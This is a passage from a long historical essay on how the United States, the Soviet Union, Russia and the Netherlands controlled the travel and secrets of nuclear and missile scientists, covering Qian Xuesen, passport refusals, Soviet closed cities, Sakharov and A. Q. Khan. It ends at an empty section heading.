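Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His brother and several of his former students fared worse, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016). Their troubles began with Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist whom the FBI allegedly recorded in 1943 giving details of atomic research to Steve Nelson, a Communist Party official. The wiretap was illegal, so prosecutors could not use the recording. After the war the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected subversion, tried to build a case by questioning Weinberg's friends.

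The government never proved its case against Weinberg, but the hearings ruined several careers and led two physicists to work abroad. David Bohm refused to answer questions and was acquitted of contempt of Congress, but he had lost his professorship at Princeton University and went to Brazil for work in 1951. Bernard Peters answered the committee's questions and denied having been a Communist, but found he could not continue his research in the United States. He moved to India and gave up his American citizenship. Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz became a day labourer, and Frank Oppenheimer, who admitted having belonged to the party until 1941, raised cattle in Colorado. The government had a serious reason to suspect Weinberg, but for most of the others the public evidence was about politics.

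### Qian's five years in limbo

Qian came to the United States in 1935. He studied under Theodore von Kármán, an authority on aerodynamics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and belonged to the group that founded its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war he had a clearance and worked on military rockets, and in 1945 the armed forces sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. According to Seton Hall University, he applied for American citizenship in 1949, the year the Communists won the civil war in China.

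On 6 June 1950 FBI agents visited Qian without warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2000), they alleged that parties he had attended as a student were meetings of a Communist Party unit in Pasadena. Qian denied having been a Communist, but the government revoked his clearance. Two weeks later he told colleagues that he was going back to China. He may have feared that investigators would find something worse, though the historian Zuoyue Wang, cited in Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen*, says there is no evidence that Qian spied for China. Qian regarded the loss of his clearance as an insult.

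Qian booked a passage, and customs officers seized his baggage, which was full of technical papers. Immigration agents then arrested him and held him at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles, for about two weeks. By 1951 immigration officials had ordered his deportation as a former Communist, while other officials would not let him leave because of what he knew. He was one of more than a hundred Chinese students and scientists whom the United States prevented from going home in the early 1950s.

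Qian lived under restrictions in the Los Angeles area and, according to the Linda Hall Library, continued to teach at Caltech. He had no access to secret work, so he turned to the theory of automatic control and in 1954 published a textbook on it, *Engineering Cybernetics*. The subject is useful for guiding missiles, and anyone could read the book. In 1955 the United States let him leave, and he sailed in September with his wife and two children. The Linda Hall Library describes the release as an exchange for 11 American prisoners from the Korean War.

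The delay probably had some value. By 1955 much of what Qian knew about American rockets was out of date, and he had seen none of the newer work on intercontinental missiles. But his training was as good as ever, and five years of restrictions had given him little reason to stay. He might have left even if the FBI had never questioned him, since his father was in China and other Chinese scientists had gone home after 1949. Still, he had applied for citizenship the year before he lost his clearance, and within weeks of losing it he decided to leave. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had urged the government to stop him in 1950, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did."

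### Qian's share in China's missiles

In 1956 the Chinese government made Qian the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defence ministry's new missile research institute. The Linda Hall Library credits him with turning a backward rocket programme into a major one. He had drafted a plan for the programme, and he lectured recruits who had never seen a rocket. He also knew from experience how to organise a large research laboratory, which few people in China did. Much of this knowledge was tacit, like the judgement of the weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed.

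The first missile China built, however, was a copy of the Soviet R-2. From 1957 the Soviet Union supplied sample missiles, drawings and advisers, and it withdrew the advisers in 1960. Chinese engineers launched their copy that November. The first longer-range missile they designed themselves, the Dongfeng-2, crashed in 1962. An improved version flew in 1964, and another carried a live nuclear warhead in a test in October 1966. Several engineers who led Chinese missile design, including Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had also studied in the United States. They had gone home before Qian lost his clearance, so holding him could not have kept their skills from China.

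American intelligence later exaggerated the secrets Qian had taken with him. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing said he had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile, and transferred its technology to China. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* (Aftergood, 2008) showed that this was impossible, because the government did not award the first Titan development contract until October 1955, after Qian had left the United States.

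China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian. It had Soviet help, other trained engineers and leaders determined to build missiles. He probably helped it to start sooner and make fewer early mistakes, especially after the Soviet advisers left, but there is no good way to estimate how many years he saved. How much he would have contributed to the United States if he had stayed is just as uncertain, though he would presumably have continued to train American engineers.

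### Refusing passports

Officials held Qian under rules for foreigners, but they kept American citizens from leaving by refusing them passports. For most of the country's history, Americans had not needed a passport to leave, except in wartime. The controls imposed in 1941 outlasted the war, and a 1952 law allowed the President to require passports during any declared emergency. The State Department's Passport Division, which Ruth Shipley ran from 1928 to 1955, decided each application. *Collier's* magazine titled its 1953 profile of her "You Don't Go If She Says No." *No Right to Leave the Nation* (2020), a history of passport refusals, identifies the division as a central institution of the national security state.

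Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist, was among the scientists it refused. He had spoken against the hydrogen bomb and loyalty oaths, and had raised money for the defence of Sidney Weinbaum, a colleague convicted of lying about Communist Party membership. Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)* records that he applied in January 1952 to go to England, where the Royal Society was to discuss his work on protein structure. Shipley replied that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States." According to Academy of Achievement's *Linus Pauling*, officials also told him that his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough. Months earlier, Soviet chemists had denounced his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism.

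Albert Einstein and a senator protested publicly, and Pauling received a passport on his fourth attempt, valid for a few months in England and France. Some later accounts suggest that the refusal kept him from discovering the structure of DNA, because he missed a chance to see X-ray photographs in London. But he spent part of that summer in England, months before he proposed his own mistaken structure, so the lost trip cannot fully explain his failure.

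The division could also stop a trip by delaying its decision. Pauling planned to attend the Indian Science Congress, which opened on 2 January 1954. In an account kept at Oregon State University (1954), he wrote that the State Department told him on 31 December that it would take no action before 4 January, so he withdrew his application. The department turned him down again on 1 October. Later that month he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the department gave him a passport to collect the prize. The department did not base any of these decisions on secrets he might reveal.

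The Supreme Court limited this power in June 1958, in *Kent v. Dulles*. The department had refused to process a passport application from Rockwell Kent, an artist, because he would not swear whether he had ever been a Communist. The Court ruled for him by five votes to four. It held that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and that Congress had not authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. The dissenters replied that Congress had passed travel controls in 1918 and 1941 precisely so that officials could stop people whose journeys might harm national security, and had renewed them in 1952. Because the majority found that Congress had not given the Secretary this power, it did not decide whether Congress could.

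On the same day, the Court decided the case of Weldon Bruce Dayton, a physicist who had worked on federal projects. He had accepted a research post at the Tata Institute in Bombay, where Bernard Peters was by then working. *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958) describes how the State Department denied Dayton a passport, partly on the basis of a confidential file he could not read. The department was mainly concerned about his friendship with a neighbour, Alfred Sarant, whom it linked to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. It was right to suspect Sarant, who had fled in 1950 with Dayton's wife and later became a leading electronics engineer in the Soviet Union. But the department's published findings described only Dayton's associations, and the Court ruled that these were not a valid reason to refuse him a passport. The passport rules had kept Dayton from his job for four years but had not stopped Sarant, who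 left through Mexico, where Americans could go without a passport.

Congress had also passed a law in 1950 denying passports to members of Communist organisations. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down because it applied to all members, regardless of what they knew or intended.

### What the government can do now

Since 1978 Americans have generally needed a passport to leave the country even in peacetime, so the grounds for refusing one matter more than they did in Kent's time. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Haig v. Agee* (1981) restored some of the government's power over passports. The State Department had revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was travelling abroad to expose the agency's undercover staff. The Court upheld the revocation because it rested on his conduct. Agee had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that he was causing serious damage to national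 security, which made the ruling easier. Ten years later Congress wrote the protection for beliefs into law. The U.S. Code's *Impermissible basis for denial of passports* (2023) bars the government from refusing or revoking a passport because of speech, beliefs or memberships that the First Amendment would protect inside the United States.

The grounds for denying a passport in the current eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, include a felony arrest warrant, a court order forbidding departure, large unpaid taxes and activities abroad that are causing or likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. Neither holding a clearance nor knowing secrets is on the list. The State Department might use the "serious damage" rule against a weapons designer who went to work for a hostile government, but it would need evidence about what the designer was doing or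 was likely to do abroad.

Revoking a passport also works poorly once the person has left. In June 2013 the State Department revoked the passport of Edward Snowden, a contractor who had given secret intelligence documents to journalists, after prosecutors obtained a warrant for his arrest. Snowden was already in Hong Kong. He flew to Moscow, could not travel further and has lived in Russia since.

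For most people with clearances, the practical restriction is that they must get approval before private trips abroad. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the number of contractors' employees with clearances at more than a million. Even a day trip to Canada or Mexico counts as foreign travel, as does leaving an airport's transit zone during a layover, according to ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets these rules, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees* that an agency should refuse a trip only if it poses an unacceptable risk. The threat of losing a clearance deters people who want to keep their jobs, but not an expert who has decided to emigrate. The Atomic Energy Act separately forbids Americans to help produce nuclear material abroad without authorisation, but it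 does not restrict their travel.

Foreign nationals have less protection. Immigration law allows the President to set rules for their departure as well as their arrival, and the regulations let officials block the departure of anyone they believe is likely to disclose secret defence information. Officials could still stop a foreign scientist in Qian's position from leaving today.

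## Soviet closed cities and limits on leaving the country

No Soviet citizen could leave the country without the state's permission, so Soviet officials did not need a legal reason each time they kept a scientist from going abroad, whereas American officials needed one for scientists such as Pauling and Qian. People who made nuclear weapons also needed permission to leave town. From 1946 the state housed many of them in fenced settlements that appeared on no public map, and for about ten years it seldom let them leave.

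### Arzamas-16

In April 1946 the Soviet government set up a laboratory in Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometres from Moscow, to design its first atomic bomb. The physicist Yuli Khariton led the scientific work, and Pavel Zernov, a general, ran the site. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), officials first called the place Arzamas-60, after a city 60 kilometres away, then changed the name to Arzamas-16 because they worried that the number would give away its location. By 1948 they had cut the town off from the outside world and erased its residents from the census. Scientists had to write their reports by hand, because the authorities did not trust typists, and they used code words such as "zero points" for neutrons.

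Prisoners built Sarov and Ozersk, the plutonium town in the Urals. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, counts about 10,000 of them at Sarov in late 1947 and more than 20,000 at Ozersk. The security police (the KGB from 1954) feared that the prisoners would reveal what they had seen once they were free. They tried not to send prisoners with less than three years left to serve, and when the building work ended they moved the prisoners to remote camps at Vorkuta. After their release, the prisoners had to live in the far north or Central Asia, although nobody had accused them of revealing anything. The government first let some of them return to central Russia in 1955.

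*Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that the closed cities took two features from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps: physical isolation and a vocabulary that disguised what a place was. The timing is consistent with this, as Ozersk changed its postal address system in April 1948, a month before the interior ministry gave code names to its special camps. The same police organisation ran the camps and much of the nuclear project, so its officers could apply methods they already knew. But Los Alamos also had fences, censors and a numbered post office box, and the historian Kate Brown traces the closed nuclear city to the United States. The Soviet cities were certainly harder to leave. Condon could resign from Los Alamos after a month, while the staff of Arzamas-16 could not at first take a holiday elsewhere.

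Double fences at Sarov enclosed 232 square kilometres, including the town, large woods and several technical areas that had their own fences and armed patrols. A 1947 decree assigned 1,400 guards to the site. In another zone outside the main fence, every resident needed a permit, and visitors could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms. Only people who worked in a closed town and close relatives of its residents could enter it, according to openDemocracy's *Behind the wire*.

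Recruits needed a recommendation from someone already in the programme and had to pass a security police investigation of their past. From 1959 the KGB also searched its files for information on the relatives of people at such sites. New residents signed a pledge not to reveal anything that could help an outsider find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Censors read residents' letters, and residents could not make private telephone calls outside the city.

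Closed-city residents had identity papers that gave a false place of residence, usually the regional capital. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* quotes Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozersk but had a birth certificate from Chelyabinsk. When she visited her grandmother in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her to end any conversation about where she came from.

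In the early years, residents could leave only for work, medical treatment or a family emergency. Security officers approved the route, checked how long the trip took and supplied a cover story. From 1954 the directors of nuclear sites, together with the KGB, could let selected workers leave for a holiday or to study. Workers who spent their holiday inside the fence received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 all residents received passes for day trips. Bukharin writes that they could use these at any time, while Gateway to Russia reports that the limit was at first one trip a week and that anyone who returned late could lose the pass for three months. By then the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had less to fear if a foreign agent located one of the towns.

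The Soviet Union had ten closed nuclear cities by 1957. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) puts their population at about 750,000, of whom an estimated 130,000 worked at nuclear facilities. Most residents were therefore workers' relatives or people who worked in services such as schools and shops. The armed forces and the space industry also had closed towns. Russia had 38 closed towns of all kinds in 2021, though the total has risen and fallen as official definitions changed.

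### Why many residents wanted the fence

The state compensated residents of the closed cities for the restrictions. Wages were 15 to 20 per cent above the normal rate, medical care was better, and the shops had food when shops elsewhere did not. At one point the residents of Ozersk owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Crime was also low because outsiders could not get in.

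Working in a closed city also protected some scientists. Hargittai, who wrote a book about Soviet scientists, notes that the physicist Yakov Zeldovich found refuge at Arzamas-16 when he got into trouble in Moscow during Stalin's last years, a time of antisemitic persecution. Khariton was also Jewish, and the police had sent his father to the Gulag. He led the laboratory's scientific work for 46 years, living in what Hargittai calls a "golden cage" and travelling in a private railway car.

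Residents of Ozersk voted to keep the city closed when the government polled them in 1989 and 1999. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. By 1999 the closed cities were poor and had lost most of their special supplies, but residents still valued the fence as protection against crime. The votes are the best evidence that people accepted the restrictions, although those who disliked them most may already have moved away. The votes are also little help in judging attitudes in the Stalin years, when the rules were much harsher and the government did not ask residents for their views.

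Residents did not always know the health risks they were accepting. The plutonium plant at Ozersk dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which caused a health crisis in the city and in villages downstream. In 1957 a tank of waste exploded and contaminated a large area. The government did not admit the explosion until 1989, so secrecy rules meant to guard against foreign spies also prevented families living beside the plant from learning of the danger.

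### The First Department

Most Soviet scientists lived in ordinary cities, and the state controlled them mainly at work. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes a March 1948 instruction that required every enterprise to have an office for guarding secrets, in direct contact with the security police. From 1965 this office was called the First Department. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) reports First Departments in bakeries and sewing factories as well as in universities and research institutes. Their staff were not usually KGB officers, but the KGB had a say in who ran them. Defence sites also had a deputy director for security, usually a KGB officer, who could recruit informers among the staff.

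The First Department stored secret papers, recorded who borrowed them and passed applications for clearance to the KGB. Applicants supplied an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. For the two higher levels of clearance, the KGB searched its own and the police's records for the previous five years. It looked more closely at anyone with relatives or acquaintances in capitalist countries. Under rules issued in 1972, keeping in touch with such relatives was normally a reason to refuse clearance. In 1987 the government added another reason, having a close relative who had applied to emigrate. Anyone who married had to go through the check again.

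Managers could not tell rejected applicants that the KGB had turned them down, and had to invent another reason. Soviet employees could not correct mistakes in files they were not supposed to know about, whereas an American who faces losing a clearance receives a letter listing the concerns and can answer it.

By the mid-1980s the KGB was carrying out up to 2.5 million checks a year. Its leaders had complained since the late 1950s that there were too many, and the KGB's own reviews in 1988 confirmed this. One review of specialists who travelled abroad found that more than 70 per cent of those with the higher clearances never came into contact with a state secret. In the Ulyanovsk region, 26 per cent of the people on the clearance files had no connection with secret work. Lezina suggests that the numbers stayed high for so long partly because control over clearances gave the KGB power over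 careers throughout the economy.

First Departments often cared more about a document than about the information in it. In 1954 an engineer at a missile institute lost two copies of a test report stamped secret. A commission decided that the report contained nothing secret, but the institute still searched for months, both on its own premises and at three other institutes, without success. In 1969 engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and had a report of some 350 pages typed, then learned that a new order had made all reports on foreign visits secret. The First Department told them to copy the report out by hand so that cleared typists could retype it, and relented only under pressure from the head of the organisation. Before public holidays, staff sealed the photocopiers in case someone used them to print anti-Soviet material.

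The KGB also relied on informers and on reading the mail. In the late 1960s, about 166,000 people secretly worked for it as agents, almost three times the number of its officers. In 1969 it ordered staff to open every letter sent abroad by people at the most important nuclear and defence sites and by their neighbours.

The Soviet Union used much of this system to control opinion. In Ukraine in 1986, the KGB opened ten preliminary files on treason by espionage and 298 on anti-Soviet agitation. The controls may have deterred spies, so the small number of espionage files does not prove that they were useless. But the figures suggest that the officers who were supposed to guard secrets spent more of their time on jokes, leaflets and church attendance than on spies.

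### Foreign visitors and trips abroad

From 1948, people with access to secrets could not have contact with foreigners unless their job required it. Under rules from the early 1970s, an institute had to agree a foreign scientist's visit and its programme with the KGB at least five days ahead. It also kept a KGB-approved list of employees it trusted to meet foreigners.

A scientist who wanted to attend a conference abroad went through a separate check. The KGB looked into the scientist's knowledge of secrets, contacts with foreigners and earlier trips, and gave its opinion to a Communist Party travel commission. In 1986, 2,822 people from Ukraine travelled to capitalist and developing countries on business. Only 188 of them knew secrets, and 413, about one in seven, were KGB agents. That year the authorities refused exit visas to 421 people, citing knowledge of secrets in 103 cases and compromising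 information in the other 318.

A bad report from a trip could bar a scientist from further travel. A researcher interviewed by Centropa could not go abroad for six years after an interpreter reported on him, and he saw his American colleagues only when they visited him. He regained permission because a former supervisor with influence in the Academy of Sciences persuaded its foreign department to get the KGB to reconsider.

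### Applying to emigrate

Emigration required a separate permission, which the state considered mainly for people who said they were joining relatives abroad. In practice this meant Jews, ethnic Germans and Armenians. According to Zborovsky's *Who Were the Refuseniks?*, Jewish applicants needed an invitation from family in Israel (or from someone posing as family), an employer's reference and their parents' consent. Employers would give the reference only if the applicant agreed to resign. The visa and the loss of citizenship cost 700 to 800 roubles, at least a month's salary for a highly skilled professional, and for a time in the early 1970s graduates also had to pay a large "education tax". The visa office, OVIR, often gave no clear explanation for its decision.

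Relatives and minor officials could stop an application before OVIR considered it. A Chronicle of Current Events' *General* (2024), a translation from an underground Soviet bulletin, reports the case of Leonid Varvak, a scientist in Kiev with severe diabetes who hoped for better treatment in the West. OVIR would not take his papers because his mother-in-law had not agreed to her daughter's departure. When he tried to notify her through a notary, the notary's office replied that it could not accept letters containing the words "Israel" and "OVIR".

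Knowledge of state secrets was one of the standard grounds for refusing permission to leave. The rules set no clear limit on how long a person had to wait after last handling secrets. In the mid-1980s Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of five to ten years, but OVIR told some people to try again in six months and told others not to bother reapplying. JTA's *Two State Secret Refuseniks Get Permission to Leave USSR* describes a man named Milman who retired in 1979. OVIR refused him when he applied eight years later, and he was 78 when officials agreed that his secrets no longer mattered.

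Officials also cited security when there were no secrets to protect. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2021) records that a colonel refused to let the dissident Viktor Nekipelov leave the country "on security grounds". Nekipelov replied that he had never had access to state secrets, that the authorities knew this, and that the real reason was his opinions.

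People who hoped to emigrate had good reason to avoid secret work, but they could not always avoid it. Shimon Shnirman, a young man in the Ukrainian city of Zaporozhe, refused military service because it might give him access to classified material. In 1983 a court sentenced him to three years in a strict-regime prison camp, according to the Wende Museum's *The Wave of Arrests of Hebrew Teachers*.

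Scientists who applied to emigrate usually lost their careers, whether or not they knew any secrets. Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union* reports that some lost their posts the same day. Institutes could also bar them from laboratories, computers and specialist libraries. The Scientist's *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles* describes Magarshack, a theoretical physicist who had headed a laboratory in Leningrad. He worked as a lifeguard during his eleven-year wait to leave, and many of his colleagues were afraid to talk to him. Genis, a mathematician with a doctorate, could get only menial work after he applied in 1977. Refusing such jobs was risky because unemployment was a crime.

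Zborovsky thinks there were probably never more than 12,000 refuseniks, as people whom OVIR had refused permission to emigrate came to be called. That figure, small for a country of more than 250 million, excludes everyone who decided not to apply after seeing what happened to the refuseniks. The state got almost no scientific work from the scientists it kept in the country.

### Andrei Sakharov

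Sakharov knew important secrets from his work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He joined the project in 1948, moved to Arzamas-16 in 1950 and supplied some of the main ideas for the first Soviet thermonuclear weapons. The government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour three times. At first he believed in the work so firmly that he proposed using thermonuclear devices to destroy foreign ports. In the late 1950s he began to worry about the deaths that fallout from nuclear tests would cause, and in 1961 he objected when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume testing.

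In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. It circulated underground, and *The New York Times* published it in July. The government removed him from secret work, and he went back to civilian physics in Moscow. Oppenheimer had also lost his access to secrets after giving unwelcome opinions on policy, but he could still travel. When Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, Soviet officials would not let him go to Oslo because of the secrets he knew, and his wife, Yelena Bonner, accepted the prize for him.

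In January 1980, after Sakharov had condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the police stopped his car in Moscow. Officials told him that he had lost his state awards and, without charge or trial, put him on a plane to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. There a policeman sat outside his flat, he had no telephone, and the KGB stole the manuscript of his memoirs. He went on hunger strike in 1981 to get his stepson's wife permission to leave the country, and again in 1984 and 1985 so that his own wife, Yelena Bonner, could have medical treatment abroad. Hospital staff force-fed him. The authorities eventually let both women go.

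In February 1986 Gorbachev told a French newspaper that Sakharov could not leave the country because he still knew secrets of special importance. That December, Gorbachev had a telephone installed in Sakharov's flat, called him and invited him to return to Moscow. Sakharov made his first trip to the West in 1988.

By 1980 Sakharov had been away from weapons work for more than eleven years. Some of what he knew may still have been useful to a country trying to build its first hydrogen bomb, though probably not to the United States, which had tested one before the Soviet Union did. Soviet newspapers accused him of giving away secrets, but prosecutors never did. Sending him to Gorky kept him away from the foreign reporters he had met regularly in Moscow during the 1970s, but it did little to protect bomb designs, which he could have revealed at any time in those years.

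### Russian law since 1991

In May 1991, seven months before the Soviet Union broke up, its parliament passed a law that recognised a citizen's right to leave the country. The law took full effect in Russia in 1993. It still let officials stop people who knew state secrets from leaving, normally for up to five years after they last had access to those secrets.

Russia replaced this with its own law in August 1996, which remains in force with amendments. The secrecy restriction applies to people who have had access to information at the two highest secrecy levels and have signed an employment contract that limits their travel. It lasts for up to five years after their last contact with the secrets, and a government commission can extend the total to ten. People under the restriction can appeal to the commission and to the courts. On paper this was a large improvement, since it set a fixed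 time limit and covered only those who had accepted the restriction in writing.

The security service kept much of its power in practice. JTA's *Post-Communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave* describes the case of Masarsky, who had once worked at a submarine plant. The information he knew had since become public, but the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor, argued that officials had declassified it improperly and extended his travel ban to 1999. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case in 2006, but the restriction is still law. Since December 2023, people under a travel ban have also had to hand in their passports within five days.

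The nuclear cities are still closed to outsiders. Residents now travel much more freely, with limits that depend on the secrets they know. A couple in Sarov told Russian Life (2020) that their daughter could visit them but her husband and son could not. People from nearby villages who work in the city's shops enter on temporary passes and have to leave by nightfall.

First Departments survive too, and The Moscow Times (2015) reports that they exist at all Russian universities and research institutes. At a meeting in October 2015, staff at a biology institute of Moscow State University were told to seek the First Department's approval before publishing, "despite the obvious absurdity of the whole situation", according to the minutes. T-invariant's *Don't leave room 663* (2025) reports that the university has since begun to audit all its staff's publications and speeches. In 2019 the science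 ministry asked institutes for five days' notice of meetings with foreign scientists, much like the Soviet rule, but it withdrew the request a year later. The FSB also takes an interest in institutions that hold few state secrets. A former instructor at a ballet academy in St Petersburg told RFE/RL that FSB officers were monitoring the staff's loyalty.

The greatest risk for scientists is now a charge of treason. In 2012 a court sentenced two professors from St Petersburg, Yevgeny Afanasyev and Svyatoslav Bobyshev, to 12.5 and 12 years in prison for passing missile secrets to China. The chairman of their department said their research involved no information that justified the arrests. Afanasyev died in prison in 2015. Parliament widened the definition of treason in 2012 to include helping a foreign state or organisation against Russia's security, even without revealing a secret, and in 2023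 it raised the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

By April 2023, Russian authorities had arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, who worked at the same Novosibirsk institute on high-speed aerodynamics, a field relevant to hypersonic missiles. In an open letter, colleagues wrote that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks and found nothing restricted in them. In 2024 courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years and Shiplyuk to 15. In 2022 the FSB took Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist from the same city, from a hospital where he was being treated for advanced cancer. He died in Moscow two days later. His family said the case against him concerned lectures in China that the FSB had approved.

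Treason trials in Russia are closed to the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these men gave away something important. But if the colleagues and the family are right, scientists can follow the rules on publication and foreign contact and still go to prison. In that case, the safest course for a Russian scientist in such a field is to avoid foreigners altogether.

### What stayed secret and what got out

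Soviet secrecy about uranium enrichment worked well. In 1957 engineers at Novouralsk, one of the ten closed cities, started a pilot plant with gas centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the older method, gaseous diffusion. By 1964 they had completed a full industrial plant, yet American intelligence judged that year that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much enriched uranium with centrifuges. Analysts could photograph the buildings and estimate their power use, but they had nobody inside to tell them what the machines were.

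By 1965 the United States had identified all the Soviet sites that made plutonium and enriched uranium, as well as the laboratory at Sarov, largely from aerial and satellite photographs. It had also learned a great deal about Soviet weapon designs by collecting radioactive debris from tests, until the tests moved underground after 1963. Leaving the cities off the map therefore hid them mainly from Soviet citizens. The fences and background checks were more useful because they protected details that only a person could supply. Bukharin concludes that the West had significant gaps in its knowledge because it lacked reliable sources on the ground.

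After the Second World War, the Soviet Union brought in German and Austrian specialists to work on its nuclear programme. Officials kept them away from weapons design as far as they could and made them wait two years before going home, hoping their knowledge would go out of date. The specialists still gave the West much of its first information about the programme's sites, leaders and technical direction. The wait also did little to reduce the value of what the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe knew. He patented in the West a centrifuge design he had worked on in the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials did not challenge the patent because a protest would have revealed their interest in centrifuges.

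Soviet citizens with clearances also spied. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a military radar institute in Moscow, gave the CIA thousands of pages of secret documents between 1979 and 1985. He signed them out from the First Department and photographed many of them at home during his lunch break. The KGB caught him only after a former CIA officer betrayed him. Tolkachev did not work on nuclear weapons, and he lived in an ordinary flat in Moscow. Someone in the closed city of Arzamas-16 would have found it much harder to meet a foreign intelligence officer, which is probably the best argument for closed cities as a security measure.

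The Soviet weapons programme produced excellent work despite its secrecy. Its scientists designed the hydrogen bomb largely by themselves, with little help from intelligence gathering, and its engineers were ahead of the United States in using centrifuges on an industrial scale. The programme had money, priority and many of the country's best physicists living in the same few towns. But secrecy made the work more dangerous. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium workshop at Ozersk, recalled that the rules often threatened workers' safety, and that his staff packed plutonium into boxes without knowing how much was there.

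Scientists elsewhere had to deal with the First Department without the same resources. In a 1977 order, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, conceded that unnecessary restrictions on exchanging information were harming the country's scientific and technical progress. At a parliamentary committee meeting in 1990, speakers put the cost of unjustified secrecy at 30 to 40 billion roubles a year, about as much as the state spent on education and health. It is unclear how anyone calculated this figure, and a planned economy wasted money for many other reasons. But Andropov's admission is hard to dismiss, because the KGB had a motive to defend the system.

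## A. Q. Khan and the former Soviet scientists

In the American and Soviet weapons programmes, one government decided who could see a design. But the gas centrifuge that Pakistan copied in the 1970s belonged to Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, studied the centrifuge while working for a Dutch subcontractor, and later sold the technology to other countries. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments feared that thousands of unpaid weapons experts would sell what they knew. They mostly responded by paying the experts to stay in their own countries and do civilian research.

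### Khan in the Netherlands

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week to learn about the machines whose metal parts he was to strengthen. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers agreed to this visit and many later ones.

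*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, contains two accounts of how the Dutch vetted Khan. In one, his clearance covered only "restricted" papers, and he received secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance for secret papers, but a security officer failed to tell the three countries' joint commission, which had to approve any employee from a fourth country. The officer had to retire. In both, Khan saw designs that Britain and West Germany had not agreed to show him.

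Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo, and several more days in a part of the site known as the "brain box". He could take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He asked some of them to photograph centrifuge drawings and offered them trips to Pakistan.

It is unclear when Khan first came under suspicion. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Dutch intelligence became interested in him soon after he started at FDO, when he asked for technical information unrelated to his own projects. The British file contains no grounds for suspicion before 1975. India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, less than three years after defeating Pakistan in a war, and Khan may have decided to help his country only then. If so, even a thorough investigation in 1972 would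 have found nothing, and only continued checks could have detected the change.

FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan that year. A secret Dutch inquiry later concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including a newer design. According to Argos (2005), a Dutch radio programme, the government began withholding this conclusion from parliament in 1979.

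### Why nobody arrested him

Dutch officials seem not to have realised how much Khan had taken. In the mid-1970s they may not have thought Pakistan was likely to build a bomb. Khan kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information after he left, and he could still visit the Netherlands. He toured the factory of a company that supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. According to the British file, the seriousness of the case was discovered in 1979.

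In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell their partners. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, but that she could not discuss its findings, according to the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1980).

Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation for why Khan stayed free. He told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan, in 1975 and again in 1986, because it wanted to follow his activities. Lubbers was recalling events from decades earlier.

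Dutch prosecutors eventually charged Khan over two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. A court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on a technicality, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The letters were probably easier to prosecute than the original theft, because his employers had given him many of the documents.

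### What he sold

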